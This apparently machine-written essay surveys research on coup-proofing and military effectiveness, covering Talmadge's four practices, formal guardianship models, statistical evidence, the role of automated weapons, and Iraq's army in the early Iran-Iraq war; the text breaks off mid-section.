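# Coup-Proofing, Military Effectiveness and Automated Forces

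## What coup-proofing is and why it costs fighting power

Coup-proofing is what a ruler does to keep his own armed forces from overthrowing him. Political scientists have long argued that the same measures make an army fight worse, so that a ruler who guards against his officers becomes weaker against foreign enemies. Drones, automated command systems and, further off, weapons that need no soldiers raise the question of whether a ruler could have an army that is both loyal and competent.

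A coup is an attempt by soldiers or other members of the state apparatus to remove the ruler by force or the threat of it. Unlike rebels, who attack the state from outside, coup plotters already work for it, and there are usually few of them. Edward Luttwak, whose 1969 handbook shaped most later thinking about coups, described plotters who infiltrate a small but critical part of the state apparatus and use it to cut the government off from the rest. Success depends on a few units quickly taking the key points of the capital, so that everyone else has to choose between accepting the new rulers and starting a civil war. In *Coup-Proofing*, an article on Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria that later writers still start from, Quinlivan (1999) reports fifty-five attempted coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, half of them successful.

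A ruler with that sort of history around him faces the guardianship dilemma, in which an army strong enough to protect him is also strong enough to overthrow him. *Coup-Proofing and Civil War* (Sudduth 2016) describes two responses. He can make officers less willing to move against him by giving them money, equipment and privileges, or he can make them less able to. The first approach is risky because a richer army is also better equipped to seize the capital, and officers who come to expect cuts have a reason to strike before the cuts arrive. Sudduth therefore uses "coup-proofing" only for the second approach, while Quinlivan's broader usage includes the money too. The second approach does the damage in war, so most of what follows is about it.

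### The measures, and what each does to a plotter

Quinlivan defines coup-proofing as "the set of actions a regime takes to prevent a military coup". He finds five elements in the three countries he studies. The regimes rely on family, ethnic and religious loyalties to fill the posts that matter most in a coup. They maintain an armed force parallel to the regular army, and several security agencies that watch the army and one another. They also foster technical skill among regular officers, and they fund all of these measures.

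Counterbalancing means keeping several armed forces that report separately to the ruler, so that each can check the others. Its best-known form is the parallel force, which can be smaller than the army and need not be able to win a civil war. According to Quinlivan, it must be loyal, close to the capital, and strong enough to fight any disloyal units that turn up there, which in practice means having its own tanks and artillery and a chain of command that bypasses the defence ministry. A colonel who might have taken the palace with one brigade now has to plan for a battle. He needs more brigades, so he must recruit more plotters and exchange more messages with them, each of which could leak. Albrecht and Eibl (2018), who separate coups by elite officers from coups by lower-ranking combat officers, describe counterbalancing as a way to make it harder for plotters to coordinate.

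The security agencies make it more dangerous for plotters to talk to each other. Quinlivan compares the agencies to rival sellers with a single demanding buyer, the ruler. Because their work overlaps, an agency that misses a plot risks having another agency find it. He also notes that an army endangers the ruler when it acts against him, while a security service can bring him down just by doing nothing.

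Loyalty promotion means choosing officers for political reliability, family, sect or tribe rather than skill. It shrinks the pool of people a plotter can safely approach, since the officers near the capital owe their careers, and perhaps their lives, to the ruler. But a trusted clan can fill the bodyguard and the sensitive commands and still be too small to fill a field army. Quinlivan calculates that a community must number more than 70,000 to supply the 10,000 or so lower-ranking troops of a single division, even if every man in it between twenty and thirty-nine joins up. So the ruler recruits widely for the regular forces and relies on the parallel force to hold them in check, which lets him keep a larger army than he could trust on its own.

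Officer rotation is the practice of moving commanders often so that they cannot build a personal following in their units. It is not among Quinlivan's five elements, though later writers treat it as standard. A coup requires soldiers to follow their commander against the head of state, and they are more likely to do that for someone who has led them for years than for someone who arrived recently and will soon leave. A new commander has also had little time to learn which of his officers he could trust with such a proposal.

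Coup-proofing is popular, but it is less clear whether it works. Quinlivan's main evidence is that the three regimes he studied were still in power in 1999. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which uses data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, finds that coup-proofing ends runs of successive coups and gives rulers more time in power, but that the underlying risk of a coup stays high however long they last. The army loses fighting power as soon as the ruler takes these measures, whether or not they protect him.

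### Four areas of practice, and how each one fails in battle

Military effectiveness is how well a force turns its people and equipment into success in battle, which is different from winning the war. Talmadge's doctoral dissertation, *Explaining Military Effectiveness* (2011), gives the examples of the Soviet Union, which fought badly but won against Finland in 1939–40, and Germany, which fought well but lost both world wars. She divides battlefield effectiveness into the tasks of holding together under fire, mastering basic tactics, and carrying out complex operations, which require initiative from junior commanders and coordination between different kinds of troops.

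On her account, whether an army can do these things depends on how its leaders handle promotion, training, command and information. She developed the argument in the book *The Dictator's Army* (2015), and in *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (2016) she described what each of the four looks like in an army built for conventional war and in one built to prevent coups. The trade-off is that measures which protect a ruler from the army also make it fight worse. In her version it is very direct, because the two purposes require opposite approaches to the same four activities.

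**Promotion.** An army built for war promotes officers who do well in combat or exercises and removes those who do badly. A ruler afraid of a coup prefers loyal officers, and Talmadge argues that he often weeds out proven commanders too, because an officer who wins battles can easily gain the devotion of his troops and the respect of his peers. Some of the officers who remain cannot judge a situation in battle, and others can but have learned that standing out harms their careers. An average officer might compensate over time by getting to know his subordinates, such as which company commander is steady and which one exaggerates, but rotation between posts prevents this.

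Modern ground combat depends on combined arms, in which tanks, infantry and artillery cover each other's weaknesses. Tank crews see poorly at close range and are vulnerable to soldiers hiding nearby with missiles. Infantry can clear out those soldiers, but not while pinned down by machine guns. Artillery can suppress the machine guns for a few minutes, and the infantry must arrive within those minutes, because if they come too early their own side's shells will hit them. Units can only learn this timing by training together. But a large live-fire exercise can also hide a coup, since it gives armed units an excuse to be on the roads. Rulers who fear a coup may therefore ban live fire, limit how many units can practise at once, and keep manoeuvres away from the capital. In war, their tanks, infantry and artillery have not learned to work together, so they attack one after another or stay where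 they are.

Talmadge and Quinlivan disagree about whether coup-proofing rulers encourage military expertise. Quinlivan argues that they encourage technical skill in regular officers, because a skilled officer can calculate how much force a coup would need against the parallel army and will be discouraged by the result. An officer who plans properly also leaves more evidence for the secret police to find. Talmadge argues that such rulers obstruct expertise because it makes the army more dangerous to them. The two may disagree partly because they mean different things by expertise. Quinlivan's evidence is academies and staff colleges, which teach officers individually, while Talmadge is concerned with whole units training together. A ruler can send a major to staff college and still refuse his battalion the fuel for an exercise, and Quinlivan himself mentions that restrictions on fuel for training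 flights were common in the Saudi air force. If the two do mean different things, the important restriction is the one on collective training.

An army built for war lets field commanders make many decisions themselves and gives each unit one commander with clear authority. A ruler worried about a coup does not want officers who can move troops on their own authority, because they might use those troops against him. He concentrates decisions at the top, sometimes including tactical ones, and may control favoured units personally, outside the normal chain of command. A local commander who sees an opening must then ask permission through several headquarters and wait for an answer while the enemy keeps moving. If the ruler has also split the chain of command, the commander may get conflicting answers.

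**Information.** Officers who share reports freely can coordinate a coup as well as a defence, so rulers who fear coups restrict contact between units at the same level and use informers to watch everyone. Talmadge expects this to create a climate in which officers are punished for reporting bad news. An officer who fears blame may report that he still holds a village he has lost. The harm is greater when command is centralised, because the people making every decision then have the least accurate picture of the front.

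Counterbalancing also weakens a military above the level of individual units, because the country cannot use all the power it has on paper. Quinlivan notes that parallel forces can be good, with better weapons, higher pay and longer-serving soldiers than the regular army. But the ruler is reluctant to send them to the front, even though they hold the best units and special skills such as commando operations. They also make up most of the reserve that should be free to move to the decisive point, and they answer to a different chain of command from the army they would reinforce. New equipment often goes to them first, so the troops who first meet the enemy have older models.

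Talmadge argues that rulers who seriously fear a coup restrict how the regular army trains, promotes and communicates, whether or not they have a strong guard in the capital, because even a very good internal force cannot be sure of beating a professional army that fights well. Putting the threat of a coup first is rational for them, since most foreign wars and rebellions give a government some time to recover from a mistake, while a coup may be over in a night. She expects the fear to be strongest where political institutions are weak, as under personal or military dictatorship, and where the army has a record of coups or open conflict with the government. An autocracy run by a well-organised ruling party may have little to fear from its army and can build a capable one, as North Vietnam did.

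A ruler does not have to treat his whole army alike. South Vietnam's leaders generally followed coup-prevention practices but consistently spared the 1st Division the worst of them, and Talmadge found its performance in the major battles almost indistinguishable from that of North Vietnamese units. Iraq also loosened its rules for some units late in its war with Iran. By contrast, Sudduth's review links Libya's poor showing in its war with Chad to Muammar Gaddafi's coup-proofing, which included promotion by ethnic and religious affiliation, frequent rotation, a large parallel security apparatus and limits on joint training. Cases like these suggest that such measures affect how well armies fight, but not how much of a defeat they explain, and statistical work on that question has its own difficulties.

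### One brigade through one day

The four failures are easier to understand together, as in this hypothetical case. An armoured brigade with ninety tanks, a battalion of infantry in armoured carriers and eighteen guns is guarding a river that an enemy plans to cross.

Suppose first that the ruler does not fear a coup. The brigade commander has held his post for two years and got it after the best results in the annual manoeuvres. His battalions have rehearsed attacking a river crossing four times, twice with live shells. At ten past five in the morning, a patrol sees bridging trucks on the far bank and immediately reports them on a radio channel shared with the neighbouring brigade, whose scouts confirm the sighting. By half past five, the commander has ordered his guns to shell the crossing point and told corps headquarters what he is doing, without asking permission. When his leading tanks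 reach the river an hour later, about a dozen enemy tanks have crossed on rafts, protected by missile teams in an orchard. The guns suppress the missile teams while the infantry dismounts and clears the orchard, and the tanks defeat the remaining enemy. The fight is over by eight, and the brigade has lost nine tanks. One battalion took a wrong turn and left a gap on the left. Its commander reports the mistake, and corps fills the gap before noon.

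In a second version of that morning, the same brigade serves a ruler who is afraid of his officers. The commander arrived seven weeks ago. His predecessor did well in a border clash and is now a military attaché in a distant embassy. The brigade has not practised firing live shells near its own infantry in three years, and its fuel ration keeps the tanks close to barracks. At ten past five the patrol sees the trucks. The lieutenant remembers what happened to a colleague who raised a false alarm, so he waits to be certain. His report reaches the commander at ten to six. The commander needs permission from corps to move his tanks, and corps needs permission from the capital to grant it. The neighbouring brigade knows nothing, because brigades may not speak to each other directly.

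At half past nine the brigade gets permission to attack the crossing, but the attack was planned for conditions three hours earlier. The enemy now has a bridge there and has sent sixty tanks across it. The brigade's tanks set off half an hour ahead of the infantry, and the guns fire at points chosen in advance because no one has practised shifting fire to keep pace with an advance. Enemy missile teams in the orchard destroy twenty-six of the brigade's tanks. The country's best armoured division is two hundred kilometres away, outside the capital, under a different chain of command, and nobody asks for it. At five in the afternoon the commander reports that the enemy has suffered heavy losses and the line is holding. Because of that report, the capital sends its only free reserve somewhere else.

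The brigade might have survived any one of these faults. With more practice it could perhaps have recovered from the late order, and an honest report would at least have brought the reserve to the right place the next day. Together the faults compound one another, and the false report extends the damage into the next day. A well-run brigade can also lose such a morning if the enemy has enough aircraft, and Talmadge's claims all assume that other things are equal. But a ruler has reason to fear a brigade that can set out before dawn on one man's word, agree its plans with its neighbour by radio and take a defended crossing by eight, because it could use the same abilities to seize a television station in a coup.

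### Three kinds of automation

If good soldiers are dangerous to the ruler, machines that do part of their work might reduce that danger. How much they would reduce it depends on the kind of machine, and there are three kinds to distinguish.

A remote-controlled system is an unmanned weapon that a human operator steers and fires, such as an armed drone with a crew on the ground. An autonomous system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, as some air-defence batteries can when their crews switch them to automatic. A decision-support system is software that sorts information and proposes options to a commander, who decides. Some equipment can switch between these kinds. For example, a drone may be remote-controlled while its pilot flies it to the target area, then autonomous once the pilot releases it to find a target by itself.

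Set against Talmadge's four areas, the three kinds offer a ruler different things, at least in principle:

| Practice | Remote-controlled | Autonomous | Decision-support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion on merit | A small, vetted group of operators could do work that used to need many capable crews | Software could stand in for the judgement of crews and junior officers in the tasks it covers | A loyal but mediocre commander could get better options to choose from |
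| Joint training | Operators could practise on simulators, with no troops on the roads | Engineers could build coordination between machines into the software and test it out of sight of the army | Little; staffs would still have to practise |
| Command in the field | Headquarters could watch and steer directly, so central control would cost less time | The weapon could react at once within preset limits, with no local officer holding the authority | A central staff could get through more decisions in an hour |
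| Honest information | Live video could reach the top without passing through frightened officers | Sensor records could do the same | Software could compare officers' reports with other data and show where they conflict |

In the invented brigade, a drone over the river would have shown the capital the bridging trucks at ten past five, regardless of what the lieutenant reported, and a battery of autonomous weapons might have fired on the bridge without waiting until half past nine. Autonomous weapons also have no crews to desert or surrender. But the tank, infantry and artillery units would still not have known how to attack together, and the drone might have given the capital another reason to direct every platoon itself.

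Automated forces also need people to fly the drones, maintain the batteries and write the software. Someone must also hold command access, the technical power to give orders that automated forces accept or to change their software. The ruler may find these people easier to watch than a brigade, or he may come to fear them for the same reasons he feared his colonels. The questions for each country are therefore which of the four practices its ruler had restricted, whether machines took over that work or only related work, and who controlled the machines.

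## How strong the evidence for the trade-off is

Most statistical studies of many wars support the trade-off, but it is harder to establish whether coup-proofing causes the poor performance, and how much of it. Rulers tend to be secretive about how far they have gone to protect themselves and how well their soldiers fight, so both are hard to measure. Other researchers have compared a few armies closely, and a few have built formal models to check whether the argument is consistent.

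### Counting forces and counting defeats

Outsiders can count a country's armed forces more easily than they can count the good officers its ruler passed over, so much of the statistical work uses counterbalancing to stand for coup-proofing in general. A common measure is the effective number of ground forces. *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* (Pilster and Böhmelt 2011) calculates it from troop figures in the yearbook *The Military Balance*. The formula, which students of elections also use to count parties, squares each force's share of the country's ground troops, adds the squares and divides one by the sum. A country with a single army scores 1. A country with 100,000 ground troops scores 1.22 if 10,000 of them are in a separate guard, and 1.92 if 40,000 are.

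Pilster and Böhmelt expect coup-proofing to do much the same damage as Talmadge describes, but because battle is a contest, they argue that its effect depends on how coup-proofed a country is relative to its opponent. In the 1980s, for example, Iran and Iraq each kept a large second army alongside the regular one, so by this reasoning neither should have gained much from the other's weakness. Pilster and Böhmelt tested the argument on battlefield outcomes between 1967 and 1999, and the results supported it.

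This result calls for caution. Only a couple of dozen interstate wars fall within those years, and several of them set Israel against its neighbours, so a few armies can have a large influence on the result. The score also measures only how far a ruler splits his forces, which is just one of the practices thought to make armies less effective. A country with a single army scores 1, as Sweden does, even if its ruler moves the commanders every year and never lets the troops train with live shells. The test therefore works only if rulers who split their forces usually adopt the other practices too. Some scholars also doubt the troop figures. Pilster and Böhmelt respond that countries with high scores tend to have a high risk of coups. This supports the measure, but it also means that a high score may reflect whatever else coup-prone countries have in common, such as poverty.

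Performance in battle is no easier to measure. Scholars often use the loss-exchange ratio, the casualties a side inflicts divided by those it suffers. But the ratio also depends on terrain, numbers and air power, and an army whose officers hide bad news will report unreliable casualty figures.

Narang and Talmadge, in *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, used victory as the outcome instead and assembled a new data set on civil-military relations in wartime. States whose regimes coup-proofed, or whose militaries had a significant role in internal affairs, were substantially less likely to win interstate wars, even after allowing for regime type and material capabilities. Victory is a cruder measure of how well soldiers fight, but it is somewhat reassuring that two studies using different outcomes found similar patterns.

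Powell (2017) studied civil war in authoritarian regimes worldwide from 1971 to 2011. When the risk of a coup was high, heavily coup-proofed regimes were considerably more likely to have a civil war, but when that risk was low, coup-proofing made no difference. He attributes the difference to rulers' reluctance to send their good guard units away, which is strongest when they fear a coup. On this account, the state has good soldiers but doesn't dare to use them, which would need a different remedy from soldiers who never learned to fight together. If the ruler had something else to guard the capital, he could release the good units immediately, whereas a badly trained army would take years to fix.

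### Which way the cause runs

A correlation between coup-proofing and defeat would also appear if rulers coup-proofed armies that were already weak. Talmadge argues that rulers adopt these practices when they fear a coup more than any other threat, and their countries probably differ from others in many ways that also matter in war.

Sudduth's findings in *Coup risk, coup-proofing strategy and leader survival* (2017) make the problem more serious. She estimates the underlying risk of a coup from several indicators of an army's willingness and ability to stage one, and finds that leaders do less coup-proofing as the risk rises. A strong army can deter its ruler from weakening it by threatening to remove him if he tries. If that is right, the armies that rulers manage to coup-proof are disproportionately those that could not resist, and some of these would have lost their battles even without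 coup-proofing.

This seems to contradict Talmadge, who expects the worst restrictions where rulers are most afraid. Both can be right if a ruler fears his army for years but waits to act until it cannot retaliate. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines how dictators manage to split up their forces when the army might retaliate. It treats timing as the key and focuses on failed coups. The period after a failed coup is a plausible opening because the plotters are dead or in prison and every other officer wants to look obedient. But an army that has just lost some of its commanders in a purge will also fight worse because of that loss, and a study that counts new guard units will attribute the effect to those units.

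Comparisons within one country avoid part of this difficulty. South Vietnam's 1st Division, which the country's leaders spared the worst coup-prevention practices, drew on the same society as the units around it and faced the same enemy, so its better performance is hard to attribute to national poverty or schooling. The comparison is still not a clean experiment, because the leaders may have spared the division because it was already good or because they trusted its commander. The most informative cases, in which a ruler changes these practices in the same army during a war, are few.

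### Culture and schooling as rival explanations

Much of the literature on coup-proofing is about Arab armies, and Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, thinks it mistakes the main cause of their poor performance. In *Armies of Sand* (2019) he considers Soviet doctrine, political interference, economic underdevelopment and culture, and gives culture the most weight. He accepts that political interference did damage. But faults such as reports that conceal bad news and junior officers who wait for orders appeared in Arab armies under very different governments, and they persisted after some rulers had put competent generals in charge. Pollack traces these faults to families, schools and military training that reward conformity and make public error shameful.

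A lieutenant who withholds a bad report fits both Pollack's cultural account and Talmadge's political one, so more examples of this don't help decide between them. A better test is a case where politics varies and culture does not, and Vietnam comes close. North and South shared a language and much else, but their governments treated their armies differently, and the armies fought very differently. This is good evidence that politics can matter a great deal independently of culture, though it doesn't show that culture was unimportant in Egypt. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, is a difficult case for Pollack. Its members were Arabs, but no president feared a coup from them, and by most accounts its small units fought Israel with considerable skill in 2006. However, Hezbollah could choose its recruits and train them for years, which a conscript army cannot do. Cultural explanations are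 also weakened because researchers often infer the culture from the behaviour they want to explain.

Other scholars had found that democracies fight better than autocracies. In *Democracy and Military Effectiveness* (2004), Stephen Biddle and Stephen Long argue that much of this apparent advantage comes from things that often accompany democracy, including better-educated soldiers, harmonious relations between soldiers and politicians, and a Western cultural background. Their result supports the idea that relations between a government and its army affect fighting, independently of whether the government is elected. It also suggests that a study which leaves out education will count some of the harm from poor schooling as harm from coup-proofing, because states with frequent coups often have poor schools too.

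Pollack, like Biddle and Long, gives good reasons to think that coup-proofing explains less of any particular defeat than the strongest advocates of that explanation suppose. These works do not show that coup-proofing is harmless, and Pollack counts it among the causes of defeat. If a ruler stops coup-proofing, his army may improve only as far as schooling and training habits allow.

### A model in which danger makes generals loyal

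The guardianship dilemma assumes that a stronger army is more dangerous to its ruler. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, object that this ignores what happens after a coup. A general who takes power inherits the ruler's enemies, and if those enemies are formidable he may prefer not to attempt a coup.

In their model a ruler appoints a general and gives him forces. The general stays loyal or attempts a coup, and then whoever holds power has to face an outside threat, which can be foreign or domestic. The chance of winning any fight is one side's strength divided by the combined strength of both, where an army's strength is its resources multiplied by its general's skill. Personal rule is worth 1 to the general, and death or prison is worth 0. His privileges under the present ruler are worth some amount *b*, and a coup costs him *c* whether or not it succeeds. If the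 army's strength is *A*, the ruler's guard has strength 1 and the outside threat has strength *T*, the general stays loyal when

*b* × *A*/(*A*+*T*) ≥ *A*/(*A*+1) × *A*/(*A*+*T*) − *c*

The left side is what he gets by staying loyal and beating the threat. The right side is the chance of winning the coup and then beating the threat, minus the cost of the coup.

Suppose the army is four times as strong as the guard, *b* is 0.25 and *c* is 0.30, the last two being the values McMahon and Slantchev use for their graphs. Against a threat of strength 1, loyalty is worth 0.20 to the general and a coup 0.34, so he attempts the coup. Against a threat of strength 6, loyalty is worth 0.10 and a coup 0.02, so he stays loyal. The larger threat makes the presidency less valuable but leaves the losses from a coup unchanged.

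A ruler who knows the size of the threat can do the same calculation and give the general only as strong an army as is safe. With the small threat, that means an army about 2.2 times as strong as the guard, which lowers its chance of beating the threat from 80 per cent to 69 per cent. No coups happen in this version of the model, but the defence is sometimes weaker as a result. The trade-off remains, but it is worst for moderate threats and disappears for very grave ones.

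Coups return when the general knows how serious the threat is and the ruler does not. A ruler who thinks the danger is probably small provides a small army, which will be loyal but may be overrun. A ruler who thinks the danger is probably large provides a larger army, though still somewhat smaller than he would if he trusted the general. If the danger then turns out to be small, the general has the means and the motive to remove him.

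McMahon and Slantchev also dispute that a ruler should prefer loyal but mediocre generals. In their model, skill costs the ruler nothing and weapons cost money, so he does better to appoint the ablest general he can find and give him fewer weapons. This holds only because they assume the ruler can find equally able generals in every social group. A ruler who trusts only his own clan has far fewer candidates, and the best of them will usually be worse than the best officer in the country. The model also treats measures such as restricting contact between commanders as already in place, and McMahon and Slantchev grant that some of these may hurt the defence against outside enemies. The model is therefore of little use for judging the practices that Talmadge considers most harmful.

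McMahon (2015), in *Protecting the State*, extends the argument about loyal officers. A ruler who has filled an army with politically reliable men has less need to restrict it in other ways and can trust it with more power. Promoting for loyalty might then make an army fight better overall, if allowing exercises and initiative more than makes up for the lost talent. McMahon examines this possibility in the Iraqi forces during the war with Iran. The argument seriously challenges any account that assumes each additional coup-proofing measure does more harm.

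The claim that danger produces loyalty has some statistical support. Talmadge and Piplani (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, found that the risk of a coup declines during prolonged wars between states. They attribute the decline instead to war closing off many of the ways elites plot and carry out coups, and the statistics would look much the same under either explanation. Talmadge adds elsewhere that even very pressing foreign threats may displace a ruler's fear of his own army only slowly and partially. That is what one would expect if the general's incentives change on the first day of a war but the ruler cannot see the change.

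### Armies that stand aside

The general in that model has only two choices, but armies have at least one more, which is to defect. Soldiers defect when they refuse to fight for the ruler, by deserting, surrendering or standing aside, without staging a coup. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine, 2022) models defection as a second form of disloyalty, alongside coups. In the model, a dictator faces a mass movement from outside the regime, such as a popular uprising or a rebellion, and can rely on either a competent army or a personalist one, which is worse at fighting but depends on him.

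What decides the matter is how each army expects to fare if the movement wins. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, because the new government needs soldiers too. The personalist army falls with the ruler, so it gains nothing by standing aside, although it may still attempt a coup. Paine, in *Supporting Information for “Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma”*, gives the exact conditions. Let *D* be the value to the competent army of its position under the new regime, *p* its chance of defeating the movement, and *k* the share of *D* that it would keep after fighting for the old ruler and losing. It prefers fighting to standing aside only if the present regime is worth at least

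*D* × [(1−*k*)/*p* + *k*]

If *p* and *k* are both one half, for example, an army with poor prospects under the new regime, say 0.2, fights as long as it values the old regime at 0.3 or more. If its prospects are good, say 0.6, it fights only if it values the old regime at 0.9 or more.

As the movement grows stronger, a coup becomes less attractive to officers relative to standing aside, because they would have to defeat the movement themselves after taking power. Over part of the range in Paine's model, the probability of a coup is zero, yet the ruler's chance of survival keeps falling as the army's prospects without him improve. Measuring loyalty by the number of coups would therefore wrongly classify this army as loyal.

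Paine disagrees with McMahon and Slantchev about the effect of outside threats because they make different assumptions about what happens to a general after defeat. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a general whose side loses to the outside threat gets nothing, so every such threat endangers him personally. In Paine's model, he can survive and perhaps keep his rank. A grave threat then secures a competent army's loyalty only if the movement behind it is radical enough to endanger everyone in the regime, so rulers have good reason to prefer competence only in those narrow circumstances. We cannot tell from either model how common those circumstances are.

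### What a second army buys

The trade-off also depends on how much safety counterbalancing gives a ruler. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, used new data on state security forces in many countries and sixteen case studies to show that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed but is not associated with fewer attempts. She argues that additional forces work mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist a coup, rather than by making it harder for plotters to coordinate, as is commonly thought. An officer in a presidential guard can expect a new junta to disband his unit, so he has more to lose than an army officer who can wait in barracks to see who wins.

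Nearly half of all coup attempts succeed, according to *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of De Bruin's later book, so a ruler gains a lot by lowering the success rate. De Bruin warns in the book that a new force can make the regular army resentful enough to attempt a coup, and that a coup that meets resistance can grow into a civil war.

Powell had come to a different conclusion about attempts in *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012). Using a global sample from 1961 to 2000, he found that both counterbalancing and generous funding deter coups. He used a selection model, which estimates who attempts a coup before it estimates who succeeds. This is sensible because plotters who expect to fail mostly never try, so the attempts researchers can observe are an unusual sample. McMahon and Slantchev object, however, that his funding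 figures lump together everything in the military budget. A total that includes both pensions, which make officers content, and tanks, which make them dangerous, cannot separate the two effects.

Other researchers doubt that counterbalancing deters coup attempts. *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes* (Böhmelt and Pilster 2015) starts from an earlier study that found no effect on either attempts or outcomes. A reviewer of De Bruin's book for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) writes that his own work has left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups, and asks how her results on coup success would change with other measures. The disagreement may well be due to measurement, since researchers count different forces in different decades. For now, De Bruin's finding about success is more convincing than any claim that counterbalancing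 discourages attempts, because it is supported by case studies that show soldiers resisting coups.

### Ways round the problem

Some rulers may not face much of a trade-off. Dan Reiter argues in *Avoiding the Coup-Proofing Dilemma* (2020) that certain measures protect a ruler without weakening the army and may even strengthen it. His main case is Nazi Germany, where Hitler relied on indoctrination and on gifts to senior officers, neither of which stopped battalions from training or captains from using their judgement. On Sudduth's narrower definition, however, paying generals is an alternative to coup-proofing rather than a form of it. Hitler also inherited a highly professional officer corps, which most nervous rulers lack, and some of its members tried to kill him in July 1944. Still, the case shows that the trade-off depends on which measures a ruler chooses.

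Brown, Fariss and McMahon (2016), in *Recouping after Coup-Proofing*, argue that rulers who have weakened their armies to prevent coups compensate by forging alliances and pursuing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They find support for this in global data from 1970 to 2001. They measured counterbalancing with Pilster and Böhmelt's count of forces, and also looked at whether an ethnic or religious minority ruled the country. They give the example of Saddam Hussein, who feared that enlarging his conventional forces to fight Iran would endanger his regime from within, and turned to chemical weapons.

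In one comparison, their model estimated a 98.4 per cent chance that a regime representing a minority possessed nuclear weapons, against 42.6 per cent for other states. Few states have ever had such weapons, so these percentages depend heavily on the kind of country entered into the model and on a small number of real cases. Secret programmes are also hard to count, although Brown and colleagues argue that the missing ones should make their hypothesis harder to confirm. Alliances could also lead rulers to divide their forces, rather than the reverse. Hillel Frisch, a scholar of Middle Eastern armies, had argued earlier that a ruler with a powerful patron can risk dividing his forces because the patron will protect him.

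If Brown and colleagues are right, rulers know that coup-proofing has weakened their armies and will go to great lengths to make up for it. This suggests a motive for automation, though they do not discuss it. These rulers want power against foreign enemies that their own officers cannot easily turn on the palace. Alliances provide it from outside the country, while chemical and nuclear weapons require only a small number of people, whom the ruler can watch. McMahon and Slantchev mention in passing that submarines and fighter jets may add to a country's defence without being much use in a coup, and the same seems true of an automated air-defence battery. Armed drones are a more doubtful case because, unlike nuclear warheads, they would be very useful for attacking the presidential guard.

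## Iraq, 1980 to 2014: the army and its automated air defence

Iraq is the nearest thing to a controlled test of the trade-off between coup-proofing and military effectiveness. Saddam Hussein imposed strict coup-prevention rules on his army, relaxed them for part of it in the middle of a war, and restored them afterwards. Iraq's culture and leader stayed the same, so neither can easily explain why the army fought better in some years than in others. Iraq also bought a computerised air-defence network, which might let a country fight well without relying on its officers' initiative. In January 1991 that network faced some of the strongest air forces in the world.

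### The army that invaded Iran

Saddam had firsthand experience of coups. His Ba'th party took power in July 1968 with the help of three army officers and got rid of its military allies within two weeks. Saddam escorted one general at gunpoint to a new post as ambassador to Morocco. He had failed the entrance exam for the military academy and had no military background. One of his generals later recalled him comparing the army to a pet tiger. He became president in July 1979, fourteen months before he sent the army into Iran.

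Talmadge uses the regime's own papers and tape recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings with generals to reconstruct how he ran the army. Promotion depended on Ba'ath Party membership and on ties to his home town, Tikrit. He promoted a number of lieutenant colonels to major general and gave them divisions, although they had never held the commands in between. In a recorded meeting from 1980, a division commander told him that a capable officer had missed promotion to brigade commander only because he was not in the party. Saddam gave way only after a long discussion of whether to trust the officer.

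Saddam Hussein bought modern Soviet weapons but let very few officers train abroad to use them, because he feared they would come home with communist ideas. The Popular Army, a party militia he had built up as a counterweight to the regular forces, grew from 100,000 men in 1979 to 250,000 in 1980. Its recruits got about two months of instruction, mostly with small arms. It is odd that he trained his own counterweight so badly, but Talmadge suspects he thought buying the right weapons was enough.

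Saddam kept almost all battlefield decisions for himself and a small circle in Baghdad. He forbade units to retreat unless the enemy outnumbered them by a set ratio. The Popular Army and the Republican Guard, a palace force he had inherited from an earlier regime, each reported to him outside the defence ministry. He moved officers often, political officers in every unit reported to him, and intelligence officers listened in on Iraq's own corps headquarters. Because reporting a failure could mean execution, commanders learned to hide their losses, and those who did got no reinforcements. Senior officers later said that they often got more timely news from the media than from their own front.

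Iraq invaded Iran on 22 September 1980 with about 2,750 tanks, 1,400 artillery pieces and 340 fighter-bombers. Iran had about 500 working tanks, 300 artillery pieces and fewer than 100 aircraft, and most of its combat units had only 30 to 50 per cent of their men after the revolution. In places the Iraqis outnumbered the Iranians by up to six to one. Even so, the opening air strikes, which copied Israel's in 1967, did negligible damage, and the three armoured forces in the south hardly moved during October.

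The worst of the fighting was in Khorramshahr, a town of 70,000 near the border. About 3,000 regular Iranian soldiers and several thousand Revolutionary Guards, the new regime's own force, held it for four weeks with little more than rifles, grenades and petrol bombs. Iraqi commanders found that tanks could not go in alone, but their infantry had never trained for street fighting. They had to put a special forces brigade and a Republican Guard brigade through an improvised course before they could take the town. The Iraqis suffered 8,000 casualties and lost 100 tanks and other armoured vehicles in the battle. The Guard brigade then went straight back to Baghdad. On 7 December, Saddam announced that Iraq would pursue only defensive goals from then on.

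Iran's leaders also feared their army, and Talmadge finds that they promoted, trained and commanded it about as badly as Iraq's leaders did theirs. But some Iranian regulars still had the skills they had learned under the Shah, with American help. Near Dezful, an understrength Iranian tank battalion with some Revolutionary Guards stopped an Iraqi armoured division, because the Iranian crews manoeuvred and shot more accurately. Casualty figures don't show this difference in skill. Iraq lost about 10,000 men in the invasion and Iran about 15,000, so a loss-exchange ratio would make Iraq's army look better.

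### What Saddam changed, and for whom

By the summer of 1982 Iran had retaken most of its territory and invaded Iraq. Saddam apparently had as many as 300 senior officers executed for poor performance. He also began promoting men who had fought well, whether or not they belonged to the party, and giving command of Republican Guard battalions to the best tank commanders instead of his relatives. The changes were limited. In 1984 an Iraqi general published an article in an army journal arguing that training was important, and Saddam was still wondering aloud whether to bring generals out of retirement to lead companies because his junior officers were so poor.

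In February 1986 Iran captured the Faw peninsula, Iraq's outlet to the Gulf. In meetings in July 1986 and March 1987, Saddam's generals told him that Iraq would never win by sitting in its trenches, and that the Republican Guard could not attack under the existing rules. One commander very carefully asked for four to six weeks of training for each battalion.

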